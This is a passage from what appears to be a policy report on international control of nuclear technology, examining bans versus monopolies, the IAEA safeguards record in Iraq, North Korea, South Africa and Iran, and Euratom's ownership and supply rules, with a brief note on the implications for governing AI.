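The red light depends on the rule that nobody else may carry on the activity, not on an international body carrying it on instead. If governments banned plutonium-making reactors everywhere, any such reactor would be a violation, just as one built by anyone else would be under the monopoly. The nuclear test ban works this way, without an international agency conducting tests for the rest of the world.

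A ban would make violations slightly easier to recognize, since no plants would be lawful. Nobody would have to check whether a reactor belonged to the Authority, and no host country could seize the Authority's plutonium.

The consultants objected to proposals to ban atomic energy altogether, saying that enforcement by "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" would be more than people could endure and would provide no security. But they were considering a ban on all forms of atomic energy, including research. A ban on only the activities they listed as dangerous would require roughly the same search for hidden mines and reactors as their own plan.

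They had better reasons for preferring ownership. The power reactors they considered safe depended on fuel from dangerous plants, so banning those plants would eventually have ended most atomic power. Governments that wanted the electricity would then have had a peaceful motive for breaking the ban, and each peaceful breach would have made a forbidden plant less reliable evidence of a weapons programme. An Authority that ran reactors could supply the electricity, and its engineers would be better at recognising an unfamiliar kind of plant. These advantages of international ownership are separate from the benefit of having a clear ban.

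Inspection without international ownership can produce part of the same signal. A treaty can require governments to declare every nuclear plant, which makes a secret reactor a violation even if it only generates electricity. Some governments have built undeclared plants anyway, but inspectors who find one do not have to prove what it is for. The 75 per cent in the invented example could apply to an undeclared plant as well as an unlicensed one.

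The monopoly is more useful than inspection against a government that builds its plants openly. Under inspection, a country can declare an enrichment plant, obey every rule for years and keep the plant in case it later wants a bomb. Under a monopoly or a ban, the country breaks the rule when it starts to build.

### Distinguishability and integration

Whether exclusivity is practical depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, and the attempts to control them by treaty. It explains the outcomes with two variables.

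"Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from civilian to military use. When the two uses look alike, a treaty needs closer monitoring. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. When a technology is widely used in both, inspectors checking one item may learn secrets about many others.

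| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships and aircraft: treaties rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspection is necessary but tolerable | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from the 1970s: treaties nearly always fail |

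Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone". The one treaty they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Their account of rockets shows that a clear line between civilian and military technology can emerge without any change of ownership. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect civilian sites too, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

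An international monopoly avoids the problem of distinguishability by making it illegal for anyone else to run a reactor. Inspectors can then check who runs a reactor instead of what it is for, which is usually easier to establish. But the monopoly does not reduce integration. Inspectors still have to search for violations, and each site they enter may hold unrelated secrets. If thousands of ordinary businesses use a technology, the international body must also either take over a large part of the economy or stop people from using the technology.

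Nuclear technology is unusually suitable for exclusive control because it has few uses and is mostly separate from other industries. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections with the Americans in 1967, they feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that they worried about military secrets outside the nuclear programme. Searching a whole country for unlicensed mines and factories would have been more intrusive than the visits to declared plants that West Germany was considering.

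None of the 24 technologies came under an international monopoly, so applying the framework to a monopoly is an inference. Vaynman and Volpe also did the ratings themselves, and they claim only that these features matter when other things are equal. Their evidence does support the consultants' brief point in 1946 that uranium and thorium would be easier to control because they had few commercial uses at the time.

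Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone because it will resemble civilian AI and spread through both the armed forces and the economy. They suggest regulating how governments use such technologies instead of what they possess, though they concede that other governments could then respond only after the damage was done. A bright-line rule would have to apply earlier, to some stage of AI development that few organisations carry out and outsiders can observe.

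### From a clear signal to a response

Even an unmistakable violation may go unpunished, as Hancock warned in 1946. In a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In an article the next year, which Roberts discusses, Iklé distinguished restoring the military balance from punishing the violator. If the other side merely catches up, a government loses little by trying to cheat. Iklé therefore thought that the injured countries had to be ready to go further, although this would mean higher military spending and a more intense arms race.

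Forbidding a type of plant outright makes it harder for governments to excuse inaction by disputing the evidence. Roberts observes that some governments find it more convenient to dispute American evidence of cheating than to join in punishing it. They would have less to dispute if the evidence were photographs of a forbidden reactor instead of a gap in a lawful plant's accounts. But governments also hold back because a violation does not threaten them. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's.

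The difficulty is greatest when the violator is a great power. In the same issue of the *Bulletin*, the physicist Leo Szilard argued that no likely coalition could coerce either the United States or the Soviet Union. He thought an agreement between them would last only while it served the vital interests of both, so he wanted each to have a legal right to withdraw after a cooling-off period. Cavers preferred to rely on the threat of war. He suggested that a government could announce in advance that it would treat a violation as an armed attack, but only if it occurred "in circumstances indicating intent to gain military advantage". Inspectors could report a forbidden plant without proving its purpose, but governments would still have to judge that purpose when deciding whether to fight.

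## How well has inspection of national nuclear programmes worked?

The consultants of 1946 predicted that inspecting national atomic plants could not provide security by itself. Since the early 1960s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run a system much like the one they rejected, and its record is the best available test of their prediction. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire any and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

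### How safeguards work

A government first declares how much nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how the plants that use it are laid out. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the plants with their declared designs and keep watch between visits, as Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. At most power reactors, measuring the material largely means counting it, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies. Enrichment plants and plants that extract plutonium handle gases, liquids and powders, where measurement errors can hide enough material for a bomb.

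Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. After checking a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and a camera films the storeroom. If the seal is intact and the film shows no unexplained movement, the earlier measurement is still valid. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". If inspectors lose it, they have to measure the stock again, and they may never learn what happened in the meantime.

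The IAEA sets its goals in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, corrects the common mistake of treating it as the minimum a bomb requires. Each kind of material has a detection goal, the time within which inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing.

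| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The detection-time goals are shortest for the materials that need the least further work. The IAEA rules that Cochran quotes allow longer detection times in a country where the agency has concluded that there is no hidden nuclear activity.

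All these goals concern material that a government has declared. When a plant is secret, inspectors have no accounts to check, so they depend on their own limited information and on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. By the late 1980s inspectors were visiting its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, and they found all the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were experimenting with enrichment in other buildings at the centre and constructing a much larger plant at Tarmiya, north of the city. Routine inspections did not include those buildings or the Tarmiya plant. Governments had negotiated the standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, and had limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants, partly to protect industrial secrets.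 The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for a hidden plant.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991, acting on intelligence, they photographed lorries hauling away large enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq soon admitted to a programme that used electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes by weight. The Americans had used this method at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then published it because they thought it obsolete, whereas the consultants had feared an unfamiliar new method.

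Iraq had also planned to use the material that inspectors were counting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government ordered engineers to extract highly enriched uranium from its research-reactor fuel and make one bomb before the outside world could react. Inspectors came in November and correctly reported that the fuel was there, but they could not learn from counting it what the government meant to do before their next visit. Allied bombing ended the project in January 1991.

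Baker judges that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Inspectors later missed other secret work under the same type of agreement. Libya gave up a covert enrichment programme in 2003 after American and British intelligence had uncovered much of it, and Israel bombed an undeclared reactor in Syria in 2007. Baker adds that governments either abandoned such programmes or had them exposed before they produced a weapon. Wars, spies and changes of policy were largely responsible for this.

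### What the Additional Protocol added

The discoveries in Iraq persuaded governments to let inspectors look beyond declared material. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. A government that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, trade in specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium in places where the government has declared none.

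This comes much closer than the older agreements did to controlling every stage, which the consultants thought necessary. According to an undated IAEA brochure, the protocol is in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

According to Baker, the combination of the protocol and full safeguards has had no known major failure. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a programme that inspectors missed completely would not appear in the record. Few governments are known to have attempted a serious violation under the protocol. The protocol is also voluntary, and a government that plans to cheat has good reason to refuse it.

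### North Korea in 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors tested this account by sampling the plutonium, the waste and the dust in the laboratory.

Inspectors can estimate when plutonium was chemically extracted by measuring how much americium it contains. Extraction removes the americium, which then builds up again as the isotope plutonium-241 decays. The samples from North Korea indicated several extractions between 1989 and 1991, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium. Inspectors concluded that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, but they could not tell whether the excess was grams or kilograms.

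The inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected North Korea had stored the missing waste. American satellites had photographed workers disguising one of them. North Korea refused. When the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection in February 1993, the government announced that it would leave the treaty. Under a deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor from 1994 while inspectors watched, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty and extracted more plutonium. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The IAEA still says in *Safeguards in 2025*, a brochure on its priorities, that it is ready to return "if and when requested".

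Of the four cases, North Korea's most clearly contradicts the view that better-informed hosts could easily fool inspectors. The inspectors caught a false declaration within months, using chemistry that the North Koreans had apparently not expected. Other governments then had more than a decade to act on the warning but did not stop the programme, much as Hancock had feared in 1946.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

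South Africa built six nuclear bombs between the late 1970s and 1989, using uranium from an enrichment plant that no inspector had visited. The country had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA checked only certain other installations, including a research reactor. The government then dismantled the weapons, melted down the uranium and joined the treaty in July 1991.

Inspectors arrived that November to check South Africa's list of nuclear material, which included a large stock of highly enriched uranium. They found no sign that the list was incomplete. They did not report that the uranium had come from bombs, and South Africa did not have to disclose this. President F. W. de Klerk revealed it in March 1993.

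The IAEA then had to establish that no bomb or spare uranium remained. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked, interview staff and read the enrichment plant's daily operating records. The inspectors used the records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced over its lifetime, and compared the result with the stock. The figures agreed within the uncertainties. Inspectors can therefore reconstruct a past weapons programme fairly well, but here they had the help of a government that wanted them to succeed.

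### Iran since 2002

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The rules Iran then followed required it to give the IAEA the plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building it in secret was not in itself a breach. Inspectors who visited in 2003 found that Iran had broken other rules by importing uranium and experimenting with it without telling the agency. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

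The IAEA investigated Iran's secret nuclear work from 2002 to 2015, paused while a nuclear deal with six world powers was in effect, and opened a new inquiry in 2019, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. It took the IAEA some twenty years to conclude that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The agency could not determine whether the material used there was still outside its control.

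Inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent in June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The total contained at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran had accumulated this stock largely in view of the inspectors, who could report how close it was to bomb material but had no power to remove it.

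On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. They stopped work again when the United States and Israel launched further attacks on 28 February 2026.

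By late 2026 inspectors could reach almost none of Iran's important sites. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, they inspected only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). They had not checked the highly enriched uranium for about a year and a half, although their guidelines call for a monthly check. They also did not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite photographs had shown vehicles moving around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but inspectors could not measure the amount of uranium from photographs.

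Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to protect its confidential data. The United States and its European allies replied that no technical obstacle prevented access. On 30 November, ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported that the head of Iran's atomic agency had again rejected the IAEA's demands for inspection.

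The consultants expected officials to obstruct inspectors, and Iran has often done so. They did not discuss what would happen if other governments bombed the plants under inspection, as happened in Iran. The attacks badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but also ended the measurements that had shown where the uranium was. International managers would probably have had to leave too, though they might have been able to move the uranium out of the country long before the attacks.

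### About 300 inspectors for the whole world

The IAEA today has roughly as many inspectors for the whole world as the 1946 estimate gave for a single diffusion plant. It carried out about 3,000 checks in 2024, an average of just over two per site, though inspectors visit the most sensitive plants much more often and many minor sites hardly at all.

The gap is partly due to technology. Cameras, seals and automatic instruments do work that would have needed guards and clerks in 1946, and centrifuge plants are far smaller than the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Most of the sites are also easier to check than an enrichment plant. The IAEA's task is also narrower than the one the consultants had in mind, since its inspectors mainly verify material and look for signs of undeclared work.

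The estimate was therefore much too high for the safeguards that governments later designed, though it may not have been too high for the consultants' own standard, a real hope of preventing diversion. At a large plant, a lot of plutonium can go missing without exceeding the margin of error. The IAEA says that funding for safeguards has not kept pace with demand.

### How the prediction has fared

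Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and none built its first bomb while inspectors were applying full safeguards to its whole programme. The five recognised powers built theirs before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs, and North Korea left. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and most of them have never had a serious weapons programme. The consultants' 1946 forecast of rivalry implied many more bombs.

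Inspection deserves only part of the credit. Japan and West Germany had the industry to build bombs but relied on American protection. The United States pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plutonium plant in the 1970s and made Taiwan close a reactor in 1988. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries tightened their export controls. These pressures often reinforced inspection, since an ally or supplier could demand safeguards in return for its help. Governments that wanted a bomb also tended to stay outside the treaty, which partly explains the good record of its members.

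Contrary to part of the prediction, capable people have not avoided such work, and countries have tolerated it. The IAEA has recruited a professional staff, and nearly every country has accepted its visits. Its inspectors caught North Korea without running plants of their own, though they draw on the expertise of governments that do run them. Summerscales notes that all the inspectors train on measuring instruments at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

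The consultants were right that a peaceful national programme can help a country build a bomb sooner. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. The consultants were also right that monitoring only some stages of a programme would leave gaps, as Iraq showed. Inspectors still depend on the consent of the government they are inspecting. North Korea and Iran both withdrew that consent when they already had plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which the inspectors could not remove.

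Nobody has tested the case that mattered most to the consultants, in which the great powers give up the bomb and rely on inspectors to make sure none of them cheats. The recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only at plants they select, and they may withdraw material from those safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items. A government that secretly builds a few bombs today faces countries that already have hundreds or thousands. If everyone had disarmed, the same few bombs could give it a decisive advantage, so inspectors would have much less room for error.

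The closest evidence comes from the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their missiles and warheads. Both sides let the other's inspectors into missile bases, and Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these verification systems. This weakens the claim that great powers would never tolerate foreign inspectors. But each side kept enough weapons to destroy the other, so neither needed inspectors to find every hidden missile.

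## What does Euratom's ownership of nuclear material amount to?

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is an international body that owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in the European Union. In most countries, the nuclear material that inspectors check belongs to a government or a company. Six West European governments founded Euratom by treaty in 1957, and all 27 EU members now belong to it. Companies hold and use the material, so Euratom's record shows what international ownership achieves when somebody else runs the plants.

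### Title and the right of use

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) is the current text of the Euratom Treaty. Under Article 86, Euratom owns all "special fissile materials" that a government, company or person produces or imports, if they are subject to Euratom's safeguards. The term covers plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, but not ore or natural uranium. Under Article 91, national law determines who owns everything else, including reactors and enrichment plants.

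Article 87 gives most of the benefits of ownership to whoever lawfully holds the material. Holders have an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, health and safety rules, and the Euratom Supply Agency's purchasing option. An electricity company can therefore use Euratom's uranium as reactor fuel without paying rent.

Under Articles 88 and 89, the Supply Agency records the value of the material in a special account. Suppose a company imports enriched uranium worth €10 million. The Agency credits the company with €10 million because Euratom has acquired the uranium, and debits it by the same amount because the company keeps possession. The two entries cancel out, so Euratom pays nothing. If the uranium later falls in value to €8 million, the company bears the loss, and if it rises, the company keeps the gain.

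### The Supply Agency's option and exclusive right

Articles 52 to 76 of the Euratom Treaty set up the Supply Agency to give all users equal access to nuclear materials. The agency has an option to buy ores, natural uranium, thorium and special fissile materials produced in member states. It also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, whether the material comes from inside or outside Euratom. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appoints the agency's head and can veto its decisions.

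Because Euratom already owns the special fissile material, the agency's option on it covers only the right to use and consume it. Companies that trade enriched uranium inside the EU likewise trade rights of use. They may export special fissile material only through the agency, with the Commission's authorisation.

Despite these powers, the agency must meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. It may not discriminate between users based on how they plan to use the material, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions. Producers may keep special fissile material for their own needs. If the agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, the Commission can let users buy directly from abroad for a year. By contrast, the Atomic Development Authority of the 1946 plan would have decided who received fuel and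 on what conditions.

### One consignment, from contract to reactor

A hypothetical Finnish electricity company buys enriched uranium from an American supplier, has a factory elsewhere in the EU make it into fuel, and loads the fuel into its reactor. The table shows who holds which rights at each stage.

| Stage | Title | Possession | Risk of a fall in value | Right to sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
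| Contract concluded, uranium still in the United States | Supplier | Supplier | Depends on the contract | Supplier, under a contract concluded by the Supply Agency |
| Uranium arrives in the EU | Euratom | Carrier | Electricity company | Electricity company can sell its right of use, through the Supply Agency |
| Factory makes the fuel | Euratom | Factory | Electricity company | As above; the factory has nothing to sell |
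| Fuel is in the reactor | Euratom | Electricity company | Electricity company | As above |

Euratom acquires title when the company imports the uranium, but this changes little for the company, which still decides when to use the uranium and bears the price risk. The treaty does not specify who pays if the uranium is damaged or lost in transit, so the parties have to settle that in their contracts. The company only has to notify the Supply Agency of its contract with the fuel factory, because the factory will return the material.

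Euratom also owns the plutonium that forms in the fuel, because Article 86 covers material that a company produces as well as material it imports. If the company had instead bought natural uranium and sent it to a European enrichment plant, it could have owned the uranium outright until the plant enriched it.

When a Japanese company sends uranium to the EU for processing and then takes it back, Article 75 exempts the uranium from Euratom's ownership but not from its safeguards. Inspectors therefore have the same powers over this uranium as over uranium that Euratom owns.

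### Inspectors, sanctions and the defence exemption

Under Articles 77 to 85, the Commission must satisfy itself that users do not divert nuclear material from its declared uses. Operators must describe their plants, keep records, and get the Commission's approval for their methods of chemically processing spent fuel. The Commission's inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need.

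If anyone resists an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice to order it, and the president must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. The IAEA had no such court to turn to when North Korea refused its demand for a special inspection in 1993.

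The Commission can also punish companies and individuals by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, or taking away some or all of their nuclear material. It can also put a company under outside administration for up to four months, but it and the government concerned must agree on the administrator. An appeal suspends any of these sanctions unless the court orders otherwise.

These sanctions don't apply to governments. If a government breaks the rules, the Commission can set it a deadline to comply and then take it to court. The drafters evidently had in mind a company that misused its material, whereas the consultants of 1946 worried mainly about governments.

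Article 80 lets the Commission require holders to deposit surplus special fissile material with the Supply Agency or in a store the Commission supervises. This applies only to material that a holder has recovered or obtained as a by-product and is not using or ready to use. The Commission must return it "forthwith" if the holder asks. Such a store could make surplus plutonium easier to monitor, but it could not keep the plutonium from a holder with a lawful use for it.

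The largest gap in Euratom's ownership is the defence exemption in Article 84. Safeguards do not cover material that is being specially processed for defence, or that a government afterwards keeps in a military establishment under an operational plan. Article 86 limits Euratom's ownership to material under safeguards, so Euratom does not own this exempt material. As far as the Euratom Treaty is concerned, a member government can therefore end Euratom's ownership of a batch of plutonium by starting to make it into a weapon.

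France tested its first bomb in 1960, two years after the Euratom Treaty took effect, and remained a member. Other members' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons is in a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppliers can also require that the material they sell be used only for peaceful purposes.

### The court cases of 1971 and 1978

France challenged the supply rules in the 1960s. The treaty allowed the Council, which represents the member governments, to confirm those rules after seven years or replace them. The Council did neither, and France concluded that the rules had lapsed at the end of 1964. The French atomic energy commission then made several deals without the Supply Agency. It imported 116 kilograms of plutonium from Italy's state electricity company, more than fourteen times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. It also bought plutonium from Canada and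 enriched uranium from West Germany, and supplied about two tonnes of enriched uranium to Italy.

In *Case 7/71* (1971), the European Court of Justice ruled against France. It held that the member states had created a Community of unlimited duration with real powers, and that governments could not take those powers back unless the treaty expressly allowed it. The supply rules therefore remained binding until the Council replaced them, even if market conditions had made them less necessary. The court declared that France had failed to meet its obligations and ordered it to pay the costs, but did not order anyone to return the plutonium.

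The two sides also argued about whether the system had any practical effect. France described the agency's role as "purely formal". Since 1960, buyers of natural uranium had been free to negotiate with suppliers themselves, and the agency was deemed to have concluded a contract if it did not object within eight days. France said the agency had never used its power to reject one. Nearly all enriched uranium came from the United States, and France said the American authorities demanded the name of each user and the purpose of each purchase. By France's account, the foreign supplier therefore had the kind of control over use that one might expect an owner to have.

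The Commission replied that common supply, supervision and ownership belonged together as a "triptych", and that joint buying strengthened Europeans' position against a dominant seller. The judges accepted that the agency had not established a market price by balancing supply and demand, but found that it had helped to secure equal access for users in different countries, especially under Euratom's 1958 agreement with the United States. They settled whether the supply rules were binding but did not define the purpose of Euratom's ownership.

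The case also shows how little an owner may know about its property. Under the treaty, the Italian plutonium already belonged to Euratom when France bought it, but the Commission learned of the French deals only through inquiries by its supervisory department, mainly in 1968.

On 14 November 1978, the European Court of Justice delivered Ruling 1/78, which concerned Euratom's relations with the rest of the world. The IAEA was drafting a convention on protecting nuclear material, plants and shipments against theft and sabotage. The law report of the ruling, *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978), summarises the issue as whether Euratom's power to make internal rules gave it a matching power to conclude international agreements.

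Two months later, the energy secretary, Tony Benn, told MPs he had been advised that Euratom would have to join its member states in any acceptance of the convention, but he insisted that the British government had a clear responsibility to protect nuclear material in Britain (Hansard, 1979). The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 2007* (2007) lists Euratom as a party to the finished convention alongside 128 states.

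### A small agency in a large market

The Supply Agency now mainly handles contracts and monitors the market. It has 17 staff in Luxembourg, according to the European Union's profile *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*. The agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 259 transactions in 2024, including new contracts, amendments and notifications, 17 per cent more than the year before. EU electricity companies bought 13,667 tonnes of uranium that year, about a fifth of world demand, and held stocks of nearly 40,000 tonnes.

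The Euratom Supply Agency has only an administrative budget, which comes from the EU. The Euratom treaty allowed for a charge on transactions to cover the agency's running costs, but governments postponed the charge indefinitely in 1960. The agency advises companies to hold larger stocks of nuclear material, but it doesn't have the money to build up a large stock itself.

The agency's dealings with Russian suppliers show how it uses its position. Russia supplied 16 per cent of the EU's natural uranium deliveries in 2025, according to the agency's latest annual report, as summarised in World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. Russia also provided 22.6 per cent of enrichment services, a larger amount than in 2024, according to agency figures quoted by S&P Global. The agency has urged companies to find other suppliers, and by the end of 2025 every EU operator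 of Russian-designed reactors had signed an alternative fuel contract. Article 65 lets the agency choose a different country of origin for imports only if the buyer gets terms at least as good, which makes it hard for the agency to impose a more expensive supplier for political reasons.

The Commission's safeguards inspectors do the work closest to the concerns of 1946. In 2024 Euratom's safeguards covered 99.94 per cent of more than 539,000 tonnes of civil nuclear material, and the Commission found no diversion from peaceful use. Most of that tonnage cannot be special fissile material, since the inspectors also check ores, natural uranium and other materials that Euratom does not own.

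### What happened when Britain left

Britain left Euratom and the European Union on 31 January 2020, and the old rules continued to apply until the end of that year. Britain's civil stock of nuclear material included more than 100 tonnes of separated plutonium. The two sides therefore had to decide what would happen to Euratom's property in Britain when Britain left.

Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) ended Euratom's title to the material at the end of the transition period. Ownership passed to whoever already had the right to use and consume it. The article did not require anyone to move the material or pay for it, although Article 84 required Britain to pay for the inspection equipment that Euratom left behind. The difference is consistent with the special account, in which Euratom's title to fissile material had never had any monetary value.

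Companies or governments in the remaining member states had the right to use some of the material in Britain. Euratom gave up its title to this material, and they became the legal owners. But Euratom kept the right to have the material deposited in a supervised store, the right to conclude contracts for supplying it to buyers in Britain or other non-member countries, and "any other rights" that had come from its ownership.

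Britain took sole responsibility for the nuclear material on its territory and promised a safeguards system as effective and extensive as Euratom's. These commitments, rather than continued international ownership, kept the material under control. Britain's exit was also an easy test, because Britain left by negotiation, already had nuclear weapons and remained bound by its agreements with the IAEA. Euratom has never faced the harder case of a government leaving to build its first bomb, which would be closer to forcible seizure.

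### Whether the title does any work

France's phrase "purely formal" and the Commission's "triptych" suggest two readings of Euratom's ownership. It may be a legal fiction that changes little beyond the owner's name, or it may be the basis for Euratom's powers to account for material, recall it and punish misuse. One way to decide is to ask which powers Euratom would lose if governments repealed Article 86 but kept the treaty's other chapters.

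Without ownership, Euratom would keep most of its accounting. Operators have to keep records of ores and natural uranium, which Euratom does not own, as well as of enriched uranium and plutonium. Only the financial account depends on title, and that account leaves Euratom with no gain or loss. Inspectors would also keep their access, as they do for the Japanese company's uranium. Euratom would still be able to recall surplus material and take material away as a punishment, because both powers come from the safeguards chapter. The power to punish already extends to natural uranium. The Supply Agency's option might become broader on paper, because Article 57 lets the agency acquire full ownership of material that Euratom does not already own.

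Legal ownership may still help Euratom in small ways. A company that loses its plutonium as a punishment cannot easily complain that Euratom has confiscated its property, because it had only a right to use the material. The negotiators of the British withdrawal also thought the rights that came with ownership were worth preserving for material that EU companies held in Britain. But the fiction reading, while about right for Article 86, is wrong for Euratom as a whole, because the treaty's useful powers over nuclear material mostly rest on its safeguards and supply chapters and on a court whose authority the members accept.

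This makes Euratom better evidence about inspection than about international ownership. It shows that governments with close political ties will accept inspectors who can obtain a court order within days, and that they will accept international title when it requires almost nothing of them and does not affect their weapons programmes. The Soviet Union and the United States had no shared court in 1946, and the Atomic Development Authority would have required much more of them.

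Euratom also lacks the two features that mattered most to the consultants: international operation of the dangerous plants and a ban on anyone else building them. A European company that plans a new enrichment plant must tell the Commission at least three months before it signs its first contracts with suppliers. The Commission then discusses the project with the company and sends its views to the government concerned, but the treaty's investment chapter doesn't give the Commission a veto. Building the plant is lawful, so outsiders still have to watch what the company does with it.

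The treaty does allow joint operation. Under Articles 45 to 51, the Council can set up "joint undertakings", companies with their own legal personality in which Euratom and even non-member states can take part. Those articles don't stop a competitor from building a similar plant. When West European governments decided around 1970 to enrich uranium together, they did so through separate agreements and companies.

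## What have jointly owned enrichment plants shown?

Euratom holds title to enriched uranium but has never run an enrichment plant. Several groups of governments and companies have jointly owned such plants, and they differed widely on who would run the machines, who could see the designs and who was entitled to the product.

Enrichment worries governments because much of the work of making bomb material is already done in making reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. The operator has to remove about 800 of the others to reach the 3.5 per cent that a typical power reactor needs, and fewer than 200 more to reach weapons grade. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) estimates that six-tenths of the effort of making weapons-grade uranium is done by 3.5 per cent, and nine-tenths by the 20 per cent that some research reactors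 use. A working plant might then need only a few months to produce enough for a bomb.

### Two tests for a shared plant

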